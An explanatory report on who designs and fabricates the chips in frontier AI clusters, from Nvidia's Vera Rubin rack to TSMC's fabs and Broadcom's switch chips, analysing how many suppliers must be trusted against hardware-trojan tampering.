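# Who makes the chips in frontier AI clusters, and how many suppliers must be trusted

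## Which chips make up a frontier AI cluster, and how are they made?

A frontier AI cluster is a group of tens of thousands of processors that a company links to train and run its most capable AI models. Accelerators, which are processors designed for AI work, do most of the arithmetic. Examples include Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. To work, an accelerator also needs memory close by, an ordinary processor to send it data, network chips to connect it to other accelerators, and many small parts that supply power, start the machine and let administrators control it remotely.

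Few companies design these chips, fewer can manufacture them, and the same firms often supply competing AI companies. This makes the suppliers a security concern as well as a commercial one. Someone in the right position at a supplier could alter a chip before delivery, and the alteration might reach every customer who bought that chip.

### Inside one rack

The Vera Rubin NVL72 is Nvidia's current rack-scale system, a cabinet of roughly 4,000 pounds that software can treat as one enormous accelerator. In the summer of 2026 Nvidia reported racks running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius, so competing clouds already depend on the same hardware. According to Nvidia's description of the design, the rack has 18 compute trays and 9 switch trays, with 1.3 million components between them. These are the main chips:

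| Chip | Number in the rack | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin GPU | 72 | Does the arithmetic of training and inference |
| HBM4 memory stack | 576 | Holds the model and its working data beside the GPU |
| Vera CPU | 36 | Schedules work and feeds data to the GPUs |
| NVLink 6 switch chip | 36 | Connects the GPUs within the rack |
| ConnectX-9 NIC | 144 | Connects the trays to other racks |
| BlueField-4 DPU | 18 | Runs network, storage and security services |
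| Spectrum-6 switch ASIC | None (it has its own rack) | Forwards data between racks |

The memory figure assumes eight stacks per GPU, as in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Shows Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip For The First Time* (2025). Nvidia gives a total of 1,296 chips for the rack, counting only its own silicon and the memory. The parts add up to exactly that total if each GPU package counts as 12 chips (eight memory stacks, two large compute dies and two others), each CPU as six and each DPU as two. The rack total works out to 18 chips per GPU, so a 100-megawatt data centre, which Nvidia puts at 40,000 GPUs, would hold about 720,000 chips, excluding Ethernet switches.

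Following a model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers it acquires in training, helps show what each chip does. The weights reach a compute tray over the network or from the tray's solid-state drives, and the CPU organises the transfer. Kyle Aubrey of Nvidia explains in *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* that the link between CPU and GPU lets software treat the memory of both as a single pool. While the model runs, its weights sit mainly in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies inside the GPU's package. A logic die at the bottom of each stack, called the base die, connects the memory to the GPU. Each Rubin GPU has 288 GB of HBM and can read it at 19.2 terabytes a second.

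The same memory holds users' data. As a model answers, it keeps a numerical record of the conversation so far, called the KV cache. Hertz (2026), in *Nvidia Unveils Seven Chips to ‘Scale the World’s Largest AI Factories’*, notes that in long sessions this record outgrows the GPU's memory and has to move to storage elsewhere, so it passes through still more chips.

Large models run across many GPUs, and the NVLink switches carry the traffic between them at 3 terabytes a second for each GPU. (Nvidia launched the platform with higher targets, 3.6 terabytes a second for this link and 22 for the memory, but later lowered both, as Amir (2026) reported in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*.) When GPUs need to combine their partial results, the switches also do some of the addition as the data passes through. A switch can add only numbers it can read, so where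 operators use this feature, it receives values in readable form and sends back new ones.

Each compute tray has eight network interface cards (NICs), which send traffic to other racks. The NICs connect to Ethernet switches, each built around a switch ASIC, the chip that forwards data from one port to another. Operators can choose Nvidia's InfiniBand switches instead.

The data processing unit, or DPU, combines a NIC with a 64-core processor. It handles networking, storage and security for the tray independently of the software on the main CPUs. This gives operators what Aubrey calls "a single, trusted control point" for setting up machines and keeping customers apart, which would also make the DPU valuable to an attacker.

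Servers also need supporting chips. *AI DLC Rack NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, a product page from the server maker GIGABYTE, lists five drive bays in each compute tray, including one for the boot drive, and a separate 1-gigabit management port. Such a port normally connects to a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small processor that lets administrators restart or reconfigure a server remotely. The power regulators around every GPU never handle model weights, but the GPU can't run without them.

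Nvidia's rack can encrypt data on the links between CPUs, GPUs and other devices. It also supports attestation, in which the hardware produces a cryptographic report of its identity and firmware, and the customer compares the report with reference values. Both defences help, but neither rules out altered chips. Encryption hides data from anything between two endpoints, but does not help if an endpoint has been altered. Attestation checks the code a chip runs and the keys it holds, so a chip with a changed circuit could still produce a matching report. The customer also relies on Nvidia for the reference values.

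### From specification to finished board

Like most chip designers, Nvidia is "fabless", meaning that it owns no chip factories and pays other firms to make the chips it designs. Its Rubin GPU passes through many organisations on its way to a data centre, and each has little choice but to accept what it receives.

Nvidia's architects begin by writing a specification of what the chip must do, how much power it may draw and how it must connect to other parts. They consult the memory makers early because the GPU and HBM have to fit each other. The specification then goes to Nvidia's own design engineers.

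The engineers describe the circuit in a language that resembles computer code, and electronic design automation (EDA) software from outside vendors turns the description into logic gates. Much of the design comes from other firms. Some license IP blocks, ready-made circuits for common tasks, as files that the buyer cannot always inspect in full. The foundry, the firm that will make the chip, also supplies files well before it receives the finished design. *LIB-TRAP* (2026), a paper on altered cell libraries, mentions the process design kit, which specifies what the factory can print, and the standard cell libraries, which contain the basic gates already drawn.

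EDA software then arranges the gates and draws the wires between them, producing a layout file, which is an exact drawing of every layer of the chip. Nvidia sends this file to the foundry. For this GPU, the foundry is TSMC, which uses its 3-nanometre process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026).

The foundry's mask makers use the layout file to produce a mask set, the patterned plates that print the design. The fab (the individual factory) receives the masks and blank silicon wafers and builds up the circuit layer by layer over some months. Every wafer for a given version of the chip gets the same design, so a change to the masks or at any earlier step can end up in every chip of that version. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), another study of cell libraries, says such a change could come from a dishonest or compromised foundry,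 a single rogue process engineer, or someone who intercepts the design file in transit.

After a first electrical test, the GPU dies go to packaging, where they are combined with HBM, which Nvidia buys from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. TSMC's CoWoS process attaches the dies to an interposer, a thin connecting layer, and then bonds the interposer to a substrate. TSMC shares this kind of work with outsourced assembly and test companies (OSATs).

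The packaged GPU then goes through final testing, using test programs that come from the designer. These tests show that the chip does what the specification requires, but they are much weaker evidence that it does nothing else.

Contract manufacturers handle the last stage. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* lists Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among the firms that assemble and test its final products. These firms receive packaged chips from some suppliers, and boards, connectors and firmware from others, and deliver trays or whole racks. Every CPU, NIC, switch chip and memory stack goes through its own version of the same production steps before it reaches them. Nvidia says the supply chain for Vera Rubin includes more than 350 factory sites in 30 countries.

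According to *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026), attackers would most plausibly change the hardware itself during design or manufacturing, and the firmware during programming, repair or refurbishment, where legitimate reprogramming gives cover. The paper concerns microcontrollers, which are far simpler than GPUs, but I expect the same split for GPUs because it depends on who has the means to change the hardware or the firmware.

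### Trojans, trust points and reach

A hardware trojan is a deliberate hidden change to a chip that alters its behaviour, leaks data or makes it fail. Researchers describe a trojan by its trigger, the condition that activates it, and its payload, the effect that follows. Triggers are designed to activate rarely. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) gives the example of a trigger that responds to only one of the 2<sup>n</sup> combinations of n input signals. With 64 signals there are about 18 billion billion combinations, and testing them all at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years.

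Other detection methods compare a suspect chip with one known to be clean, called a golden chip. This works when someone has altered only part of a production run. If the change is in the layout file or the mask set, every chip of that version has it, so the factory can't supply a clean one for comparison.

A trust point is a firm, site, team or person that could alter a chip without the next party in the supply chain noticing during normal work. One company may contain many trust points. A trust point's reach is the share of a fleet's chips, or of its computing capacity, that compromising it could affect. Reach varies enormously. A change to the layout file could affect every GPU of a generation, while a packaging plant can affect only the chips it packages, and a repair depot perhaps a few hundred boards. A compromise is fleet-wide when it could affect all, or nearly all, of the machines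 an AI company uses.

### What an attacker might want

Trojans can damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. In an AI cluster, that means stealing a model's weights, corrupting its computation or disabling the machines, and an attacker needs different access for each.

Theft is the hardest attack because the attacker needs both a chip that handles the weights in readable form and a way to get them out of the building. Few parts provide both. Data passes through an HBM base die, but the die has no connection to the outside. A NIC has that connection but may carry only encrypted traffic. The attacker may therefore need two altered parts that work together, or one part that can access both the unencrypted data and the network, such as a DPU that does the encrypting itself. Sending the weights out could also be slow. A trillion weights at one byte each fill a terabyte, which would take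 about three months to send over a hidden channel of one megabit per second.

To corrupt a computation, a chip only has to handle the data involved, as GPUs, memory and NVLink switches all do. It doesn't need a way to send data out. Corrupting the computation in a way that serves an attacker's purpose is harder. Designers finish a chip long before its buyers decide which models to run on it, so an attacker at the design stage cannot know what the numbers will mean. Crude errors would look like faulty hardware, which operators replace.

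An attacker can disable machines without readable data or any understanding of the model. The attacker could use any part the machine needs to run, even a power regulator, as long as that part has a trigger. Scattered failures would achieve little, because Nvidia designed the rack to keep working with several switch trays out of service, and technicians can replace those trays while it runs. The attacker would need a great many machines to fail at about the same time, so the deciding factor is how many machines the attacker can reach.

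### Stopped deliveries and altered chips

Most writing on the concentration of the chip industry is about suppliers that stop delivering, for example because of an earthquake, a blockade or a better offer from another customer. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* has the same emphasis. It lists 16 risks of depending on other firms to make, assemble, test and package its products, and nearly all concern supply that is late, missing, expensive or of poor quality. Part of one item mentions suppliers "making changes to their products without our qualification", but the context is quality rather than sabotage.

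When deliveries stop, the customer knows at once, and the machines already installed keep working. Tampering is harder to notice, because an altered chip arrives on time and passes its tests, and it puts the installed machines themselves at risk.

Adding a second supplier, the usual remedy for supply interruptions, has almost no downside when the risk is a shortage, but its effect on the risk of tampering is mixed. Nvidia buys HBM from three companies, so one dishonest memory maker could reach only the GPUs that contain its stacks, but customers have to trust three companies instead of one. Market shares, which analysts mostly compile with shortages in mind, are therefore useful for estimating how many GPUs a dishonest supplier could affect, but they are poor evidence about how many people inside a firm could make a change unnoticed.

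For each of the three aims, we need to find out how few parties an attacker must compromise and how many a defender must trust. The first number can be as low as one, because an attacker needs only one route that works. The second includes everyone on any such route, so each new supplier, even a backup, can increase it.

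## Who fabricates the AI accelerators?

TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, makes the main processor dies in nearly every accelerator that frontier AI companies use. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Microsoft and Meta compete with one another in AI hardware, cloud computing or both, yet they all send their designs to the same manufacturer. The clearest exception is a new Nvidia chip that comes from Samsung. (Huawei's accelerators, which the Chinese foundry SMIC makes, belong to a largely separate supply chain.)

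The table lists accelerators that are in use or entering volume production. A process, also called a node, is a generation of manufacturing technology. Names such as "3 nanometre" label the generation and no longer give the size of any part of the chip. TSMC's 4 nm processes are refinements of its 5 nm process, and N3E and N3P are versions of its 3 nm process, N3.

| Accelerator | Designer | Foundry | Process | Position in 2026 |
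|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | Nvidia | TSMC | 4NP (5 nm family) | Widely deployed |
| Rubin | Nvidia | TSMC | N3P | In full production |
| TPU v6 | Google | TSMC | 5 nm | Deployed |
| TPU v7 | Google | TSMC | N3E | In production since 2025 |
| TPU v8 | Google | TSMC | N3 family | Transition begins |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | TSMC | 5 nm | Deployed |
| Trainium3 | Amazon | TSMC | N3P | Output rising in the second half |
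| MI350 | AMD | TSMC | N3 family | Deployed |
| MI400 | AMD | TSMC | N2 for compute dies, N3 for other logic dies | Successor to MI350 |
| Maia 200 | Microsoft | TSMC | 3 nm | Launched in January |
| MTIA | Meta | TSMC | Moving to N3 | Much lower volumes |
| Groq 3 LPU | Nvidia, from Groq's technology | Samsung | 4 nm | In full production |

For the newer chips, the process column mostly follows Chiam, Xie and Wang's *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, gives the processes for several older chips. Some of the designers have outside help. Broadcom and MediaTek work on TPUs, and Marvell and Alchip work on Trainium.

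The companies' annual reports are less specific. In the *Business* chapter of its report for the year to January 2026, Nvidia names TSMC and Samsung as examples of the foundries it uses, without matching either to a chip. AMD has told investors for years that it relies on TSMC for all its processors and GPUs at 7 nm and below. TSMC identifies its two largest customers only as A and B, which accounted for 19% and 17% of its revenue in 2025. A is probably Nvidia and B Apple. Customer A's spending more than doubled in a year, as one would expect of Nvidia, and *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) names both companies as the dominant users of TSMC's advanced capacity.

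### The move to 3 nanometres

For its first few years, TSMC's 3 nm process (N3) mainly produced chips for phones and PCs. In 2026, all the main accelerator families are moving to it. Google moved before Nvidia and Amazon, with TPU v7 chips in production during 2025. Nvidia is switching as it replaces Blackwell with Rubin, and Amazon's first Trainium3 wafers entered the fabs early in 2026. AMD was already using N3 for the MI350 and is now moving its compute dies to N2, TSMC's 2 nm process.

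Chiam and colleagues forecast in March that AI chips would take just under 60% of TSMC's N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, counting host CPUs and network chips as well as accelerators. They expected a shortage to last about two years, because TSMC must build new cleanrooms before it can install more machines. In September Chen reported that 3 nm capacity was still short, although Amazon's chip unit had won a larger allocation.

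The mix of chips in a fleet changes more slowly than the mix being ordered, because AI companies keep older accelerators running for years. Chiam and colleagues also expected Blackwell to outsell Rubin throughout 2026. A large fleet at the end of 2026 therefore contains chips from both the 5 nm and the 3 nm families, and a change confined to one process would miss much of it.

This convergence is attractive to an attacker because customers of one process share files as well as machines. Each chip design has its own mask set, so altering Rubin's masks would not affect Google's TPUs, but altering a library of basic gates that Nvidia and Google both use could affect both companies' chips. The versions of N3 are also closely related. TSMC describes N3P as an enhanced N3E, and says customers can reuse existing circuit blocks on N3C, a newer version built on N3P, with minimal design work.

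### How much advanced capacity AI uses

Among the AI accelerator designs in the table, TSMC's share of fabrication is close to 100%, and this is the share that matters for reach. Its shares of broader markets are lower. Analysts commonly credit it with about 90% of the world's capacity for advanced chips. TSMC claims 40% of the foundry industry in 2025, up from 34% a year earlier, but its definition of the industry includes packaging, testing, mask making and most chipmakers that own their fabs.

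Epoch AI has estimated how much of the industry's output the four largest accelerator designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used in 2025. Its short analysis and its more detailed model give slightly different results:

| Input | Four designers, short analysis | Four designers, detailed model | Nvidia alone, detailed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers (3 to 5 nm) | About 12% | About 10% | 7.4% |
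| CoWoS packaging | Over 90% | About 87% | 58.5% |
| HBM, by value | Over 90% | About 90% | 69.3% |

The logic figure is much lower because phone and PC processors need advanced wafers but use neither HBM nor CoWoS. Apple probably used more 3 nm wafers in 2025 than all four AI designers combined, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

Epoch estimates the supply of 3 nm wafers from TSMC's revenue. TSMC earned $8.01 billion from these wafers in the last quarter of 2025, which comes to about 400,000 wafers at an assumed price of $20,000 each. Epoch assumes that TSMC has 90% of world capacity, so it divides by 0.9 to get about 445,000 wafers worldwide.

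For demand, it estimates how many accelerators each company sold, largely from revenue and likely prices, and adjusts for unsold stock and for the weeks between fabrication and sale. It then converts accelerators to wafers:

wafers = accelerators ÷ (accelerators per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

The number of accelerators per wafer depends on the size of the dies and how many each accelerator needs. Suppose a wafer holds 60 large dies and each accelerator needs two, so one wafer could supply 30 accelerators. If 70% of the dies work and 95% of the packages survive assembly, the wafer yields about 20 accelerators, and a million accelerators would need about 50,000 wafers. These numbers are illustrative, but Epoch puts die yields on advanced processes at between 50% and 85%.

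Epoch assumes the 90% share in this calculation, so its results are not evidence for it. Epoch notes that the analysts' figure may include 7 nm capacity, and it tests values from 85% to 95%. Those values would change the designers' share of logic only from 10% to about 9.4% or 10.6%.

Wafer prices are another weak point, because Epoch uses one 3 nm price all year, although large customers may negotiate their own. Its quarterly counts of 3 nm wafers in 2025 were 4% to 13% higher than those of SemiAnalysis. Sales volumes are probably even less certain, because companies report revenue for whole business segments and Epoch has to infer the mix of chips. It also leaves out any inventory held for Google and Amazon, so it probably understates their use.

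Different timing assumptions explain most of the gap between 12% and 10%. The short analysis assumes that TSMC finishes the logic dies 16 weeks before an accelerator ships, while the detailed model assumes 10. The short analysis therefore compares the accelerators of 2025 with wafers from a period that began in 2024, when TSMC made fewer. This gives a world total of 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers, against about 3.8 million from adding up the detailed model's quarters. In both cases, the four designers used roughly 400,000 wafers.

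None of these problems could turn 10% into a majority. Chiam and colleagues forecast 60%, which is compatible with the 10% figure because they looked at a later year, counted only N3 wafers and included CPUs and network chips.

AI accelerators' low share of production in 2025 gave AI companies some accidental protection. About nine in ten wafers on these processes were used for other chips, so an attacker who altered a shared machine or production recipe would probably have altered phone processors too, and phone makers would have had millions of chances to notice. This protection weakens as accelerators take up more of the N3 lines, and it never applied to changes in a single accelerator's masks.

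Spending on a component is a poor guide to how much danger it poses. Logic dies do all the arithmetic and handle all the weights, but Epoch AI estimates that they accounted for only $7.0 billion (13%) of the $52.1 billion of components in the four designers' accelerators in 2025.

### Which TSMC fabs make them

TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025. Its website lists six large sites, which it calls Gigafabs: Fabs 12, 14, 15, 18, 20 and 22. All six are in Taiwan. TSMC keeps customers' production data confidential, but a chip's process narrows down where it could have been made.

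Fab 18, a cluster of buildings in the Tainan Science Park, is the centre of TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm production, so production of most of the accelerators in the table probably starts there. AMD's 2 nm compute dies would come from TSMC's newer sites in Hsinchu or Kaohsiung. According to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*, TSMC plans to open another 3 nm fab in the Tainan cluster in the first half of 2027 and is converting 5 nm equipment in Taiwan to 3 nm work.

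The first TSMC fab in Arizona has made 4 nm chips in volume since late 2024. It can make Blackwell, whose first Arizona wafer Nvidia celebrated in October 2025, but not Rubin, TPU v7 or Trainium3, which need a 3 nm process. TSMC has finished the building for a second fab and planned to start installing machines there in 2026, Manufacturing Dive reported. It expects the second fab to begin 3 nm volume production in the second half of 2027. By then some leading accelerators will have moved to 2 nm, so Arizona looks likely to stay about a generation behind Taiwan.

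Even so, demand for the Arizona fab is strong. TrendForce, a market research firm, cites a report in Taiwan's *Mirror Media* that Nvidia, Apple, Google and Microsoft have booked all its capacity. TSMC plans six fabs in Arizona in total, along with packaging plants and a research centre.

### Are two fabs separate trust points?

TSMC tries to make its fabs interchangeable so that customers get the same chip from any site and TSMC can move production to wherever it has capacity. AnandTech's *TSMC Offers a Peek at 'Global Gigafab' Process Replication Program* describes how TSMC aims to copy new and updated processes quickly from one fab to another, including fabs abroad. Intel has long done the same under the name Copy Exactly.

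The fabs therefore share a lot. TSMC centrally maintains the process kits and technology files that its customers design with, about 4,000 kits and more than 58,000 files by 2025. Its central research group develops the mask technology. A management system called the super manufacturing platform coordinates the Gigafabs, and TSMC says its "intelligent manufacturing" system now covers all its fabs worldwide. It is extending that system to its packaging plants.

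The separation between sites would still limit some attackers. An engineer who can adjust machines in Tainan has no physical access to wafers in Arizona. If that engineer tampered with Blackwell chips in Tainan, the Arizona chips would be clean, and investigators could use them as golden chips for comparison. TSMC's consistency would make the tampering easier to detect, because untampered chips from the two sites should differ little.

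That barrier would not stop someone who could change the libraries and recipes that both sites use, or a chip's layout data before TSMC makes the masks. Their change could appear in chips from both fabs, and comparing those chips would reveal no difference. Someone at a mask shop could affect both sites if the shop supplies both, but only one if each site has its own.

A shortage of industrial gas briefly disrupted production in Arizona in 2025. An accident like that stays local, but an attacker can use the systems that sites share to reach more than one of them.

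TSMC is short of 3 nm capacity, and Chiam and colleagues report that it has moved some process layers to other fabs to get more wafers out of its 3 nm lines. A wafer that passes through two fabs is exposed to the staff of both, so the customer has to trust more people. Neither fab can provide a clean chip to compare with the other's.

Central control also helps the defender. TSMC uses machine learning to look for unusual variation in its processes, inspects wafers and masks for defects, and allows only authorised staff to see each customer's engineering and production data. These measures would make careless tampering risky. They are less useful against a change to the approved design data, because the fab would be making exactly what its instructions specify. Outsiders do not know how many TSMC employees could make such a change.

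TSMC as a company has little reason to sabotage its customers. It has promised since 1987 never to compete with them, and customers based in North America provide 75% of its revenue. A rogue employee, an intruder in its computer systems or a government that coerces its staff is a more plausible threat. It makes sense to count TSMC's central data and systems as one trust point that reaches every site, and each fab whose local staff could alter wafers as another. By this count, making chips in Arizona adds to the parties that must be trusted, and Taiwan remains among them.

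### Accelerators from Samsung and Intel

Samsung makes the Groq 3 language processing unit (LPU), a chip that Nvidia sells to speed up inference. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, confirmed this at the company's conference in March 2026, according to SemiWiki: "I want to thank Samsung who manufactures the Groq LP30 chip for us". The LP30 is the chip inside the LPU, and Nvidia says a single rack can hold 256 of them. In August, Nvidia announced that the racks were in full production, with the cloud company Nebius as the first adopter.

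Nvidia inherited this arrangement from the start-up Groq, which chose Samsung's 4 nm process in 2023 (insideHPC, *Groq Selects Samsung's Texas Foundry for 4nm*, 2023), well before Nvidia took up Groq's technology. The choice of Samsung is therefore weak evidence that Nvidia wants to spread its main GPUs across foundries.

Groq's orders from Samsung are small so far. TrendForce's *Samsung Groq Orders May Jump ~70% to 15K Wafers* (2026) relays a Korean newspaper report that Groq raised its order from about 9,000 wafers to about 15,000. The larger order is a little under 4% of the roughly 400,000 advanced wafers that the four large designers used in 2025, though the comparison is rough because the years, processes and die sizes differ.

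The LPU also doesn't let its users avoid TSMC. Nvidia describes Rubin GPUs and LPUs as computing every layer of a model together, so a company that installs both kinds of rack runs the same model on chips from two foundries. An attacker could try to corrupt the model's answers through either foundry. To depend less on TSMC, the company would need Samsung's chips to replace some of its GPUs rather than work alongside them.

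Tesla comes closer to having a true second source. Chiam and colleagues report that both Samsung and TSMC will make its AI5 and AI6 chips. A dishonest foundry could then alter only its own share of the chips, and Tesla could compare how the two versions behave. Comparing them under a microscope would be much harder, because each foundry's process needs its own layout. Both versions would contain any change someone had made earlier in Tesla's own design.

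Other customers are trying Samsung. Wccftech's *Samsung Hits 80% Yield on 4nm Process* names IBM and Baidu among the reported users of its 4 nm process. Shortages at TSMC may push more designers to Samsung or to Intel, whose foundry the US government backs.

Intel doesn't fabricate any of the accelerators in the table, and TSMC makes even Intel's own Gaudi 3. Intel's current opportunity is in packaging, where Amazon and Google are adopting its technology for versions of Trainium and the TPU. Intel could therefore become a supplier that must be trusted for these chips without making their logic dies.

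### Host CPUs

Intel has a larger role in making the CPUs that feed data to accelerators. It makes its Xeon server CPUs mainly in its own fabs, and Nvidia uses them in the DGX B300, a server with eight Blackwell GPUs. TSMC makes AMD's competing EPYC processors and the CPUs that Amazon, Google and Microsoft design for their own data centres.

Nvidia's newest racks use its own Vera CPU instead of an Intel one. TSMC makes all of Vera's silicon on N3P, the process it uses for the Rubin GPU, so the rack's two main processors share a designer, a foundry and a set of manufacturing rules. In a server with Intel Xeon CPUs, the weights usually pass through an Intel chip before reaching one made by TSMC, so an attacker who wanted to copy them could try to compromise either company. Chiam and colleagues expect AI companies to install more CPUs per GPU, because reinforcement learning and the coordination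 of AI workloads need a lot of ordinary computing.

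## Who designs and fabricates the network chips?

Data that leaves an accelerator for another rack passes through a NIC or DPU in the server, then through one or more switch ASICs and the signal processors in the optical links between them. Nvidia and Broadcom design most of these chips for Western AI clusters. TSMC probably makes most of them, so the network depends heavily on the same foundry as the accelerators.

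| Chip | Designer | Where it works | Foundry and process |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink 6 switch | Nvidia | Within a rack | Probably TSMC |
| Tomahawk Ultra | Broadcom | Within a rack | TSMC, 5 nm |
| Tomahawk 6 | Broadcom | Within and between racks | TSMC, 3 nm |
| Silicon One G300 | Cisco | Between racks | TSMC, 3 nm |
| Spectrum-6, Quantum InfiniBand | Nvidia | Between racks | Probably TSMC |
| Jericho 4 | Broadcom | Between data centres | Probably TSMC |
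| Thor Ultra | Broadcom | In each server (NIC) | Probably TSMC |
| ConnectX-9, BlueField-4 | Nvidia | In each server (NIC, DPU) | Probably TSMC |

The trade press names TSMC as the foundry for three of these chips. Chang and Wang's *Broadcom launches Tomahawk Ultra AI networking chip built on TSMC's 5nm process* covers the Tomahawk Ultra. Broadcom confirmed to The Next Platform that every die in the Tomahawk 6 package uses a 3 nm process, which *The AI Datacenter Is Ravenous For 102.4 Tb/sec Ethernet Switch ASICs* identifies as TSMC's. The evidence for Cisco's chip is weaker, since IEEE ComSoc's *Cisco’s Silicon One G300 as the dominant AI networking fabric* lists TSMC as the manufacturer but cites only the social network X.

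The other entries are inferences. Nvidia names no foundry in the announcement that covers Spectrum-6 and its NVLink switch, NIC and DPU. It uses both TSMC and Samsung, but TSMC is the better guess for its network chips because TSMC makes its main GPUs and CPUs. The guess is safer for Broadcom, which buys nearly all its outside wafers from TSMC.

### Links within a rack

Nvidia connects the GPUs in a rack through its own NVLink switches. Proprietary links like NVLink dominated within racks until 2026, when Ethernet, the usual standard for computer networks, began to compete with them. Ethernet switches for use inside racks entered volume production in the third quarter of that year, according to Dell'Oro Group's *AI Back-End Ethernet Sales More Than Double in 3Q2026* (2026).

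Broadcom's Tomahawk Ultra is one of the chips behind this change. Because accelerators in a rack work as if they shared one memory, they spend much of their time waiting for each other's data, and a slow switch would leave expensive hardware idle. *Ethernet fabrics for AI Networking*, a Broadcom slide deck (Vaidya, 2026), reports that the chip forwards data in under 250 nanoseconds on every port.

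The move to Ethernet changes which companies an altered switch chip could affect. An altered NVLink switch would mainly affect buyers of Nvidia's systems, but Broadcom sells its switch chips to many equipment makers, so a change to its Tomahawk Ultra could reach racks built around competing accelerators. *Arista steps up its Ethernet challenge to Nvidia’s AI scale-up networking fabric* (Cooney, 2026) lists Broadcom, AMD, Meta and Microsoft among the partners of Arista, a switch maker that promotes Ethernet as an alternative to NVLink.

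### Links between racks

To connect racks, operators choose either Ethernet or InfiniBand, a faster-reacting standard that Nvidia controls. Ethernet took more than two-thirds of switch sales in AI clusters in 2025, according to Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet More Than Doubles Size of InfiniBand as the Leading Fabric* (2026). It kept about the same share in early 2026, although Dell'Oro Group found that InfiniBand sales more than tripled, partly because operators were upgrading older clusters.

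Tomahawk 6, Spectrum-6 and the G300 can each move 102.4 terabits a second. Nvidia says CoreWeave, Microsoft, Nebius, Oracle, SpaceXAI and Tesla will be among the first to install Spectrum-6. Broadcom has not named the first buyers of Tomahawk 6, but TrendForce's *Broadcom's New Networking Chip for AI Reportedly Built on TSMC's 3nm* (2025) relays that they include large cloud companies and network equipment makers. Marvell and a smaller firm, Xsight Labs, also design switch chips for this market. The Next Platform expected both to reach 102.4-terabit speeds later than Cisco and Nvidia.

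Jericho 4 instead links data centres up to about 100 kilometres apart, which lets a company spread one training run over several sites. The data then leaves the operator's buildings on cables that other people may have access to.

Customers can reprogram how Cisco's G300 chip handles data after installing it. This lets them fix a flaw without replacing hardware, but whoever controls the new programs must also be trusted, and inspecting the chip on arrival would not reveal later changes.

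### Broadcom's share of switch chips

Estimates of Broadcom's share are high but poorly documented. Rallies' *Broadcom Debuts Quantum-Safe Gen8 128G Fibre Channel Platforms* puts it at about 80% of high-speed Ethernet switching and routing chips, apparently based on a JPMorgan Chase estimate. The same page lists Tomahawk 6 at an eighth of its actual speed, so its other figures may also be unreliable. The Machine Behind AI's *Chapter 10* estimates Broadcom's share of Ethernet switches in cloud data centres at 70% to 90%, depending on the segment.

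Sales of complete switches provide a rough check. In the first quarter of 2026, companies spent $10.0 billion on Ethernet switches for data centres, according to IDC's *NVIDIA Becomes #1 in Datacenter Ethernet Switching* (2026). Nvidia's share was 21.5% and Arista's was 20.7%. IDC gives no data-centre share for Cisco, but its other figures imply about 18%.

Nvidia uses its own chips in its Spectrum switches, so switches containing Broadcom chips made up at most 78.5% of that spending. If Cisco had also used only its own chips, the limit would have been about 61%. The 80% estimate may describe an earlier period, or only the "merchant" market, meaning chips sold to other equipment makers. Broadcom is probably still the largest designer, but its share of all new data-centre switches is likely closer to 50% than 80%.

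Nvidia and the Canadian manufacturer Celestica together took nearly half of sales of Ethernet switches for AI clusters in 2025. Lightwave's *Ethernet broadens its lead in AI back-end networks* reported that Celestica was still ahead in the second quarter of 2026, with Nvidia close behind, Arista third and Cisco fourth. Celestica and Arista both build their switches mainly on Broadcom's chips, so a company that buys from both may still depend on a single chip designer.

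### The NIC or DPU in each server

A company that chooses Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack gets its GPUs, ConnectX-9 NICs and BlueField-4 DPUs from one designer. Broadcom's alternative is the Thor Ultra, an 800-gigabit NIC. AMD sells NICs and DPUs based on technology it bought with the start-up Pensando.

Some cloud companies design this part themselves. Amazon uses its own Nitro cards, Microsoft has developed the Azure Boost DPU, and Google worked with Intel on an infrastructure processor. A company that designs its card in-house doesn't have to trust an outside designer, but it still has to trust the foundry. AMD, Amazon, Google and Microsoft own no fabs and all use TSMC for their accelerators, so TSMC is the obvious candidate to make their network chips too. But these chips can use older processes than a GPU, so the designers have more foundries to choose from.

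NICs are also taking over decisions that switches used to make. In the older arrangement that Vaidya describes, the network spreads traffic over the available paths, and the NIC only slows down when it receives a congestion signal. In newer arrangements, the NIC chooses the paths and sets the speed, using data from the switches. An attacker who controlled the NICs could therefore influence where data goes as well as what it contains.

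### Who makes and handles Broadcom's chips

Broadcom reports that it bought about 95% of its externally manufactured wafers from TSMC in its 2025 fiscal year, which ended in early November. The figure covers all its products, including phone parts, and leaves out wafers from Broadcom's own factories. Broadcom also acknowledges that TSMC makes chips for some of its competitors.

Most of Broadcom's products are designed for one manufacturing process, typically at one fab or foundry, and moving them elsewhere takes a long time. This is bad for security as well as supply. If investigators suspected that someone at TSMC had altered Tomahawk 6, they would probably have no version from another foundry to compare it with.

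Broadcom relies on outside firms for most of its assembly and testing, and it names TSMC, ASE, SPIL, Amkor and Foxconn. TSMC is therefore involved in two stages of Broadcom's production, although Broadcom does not say which firm packages which chip.

After packaging, Broadcom keeps most of its inventory in a warehouse in Malaysia, and distributors account for 48% of its revenue. Someone in the warehouse couldn't redesign a chip but might replace or tamper with finished parts. Although many products pass through the warehouse, an attacker there would have to interfere with chips one by one.

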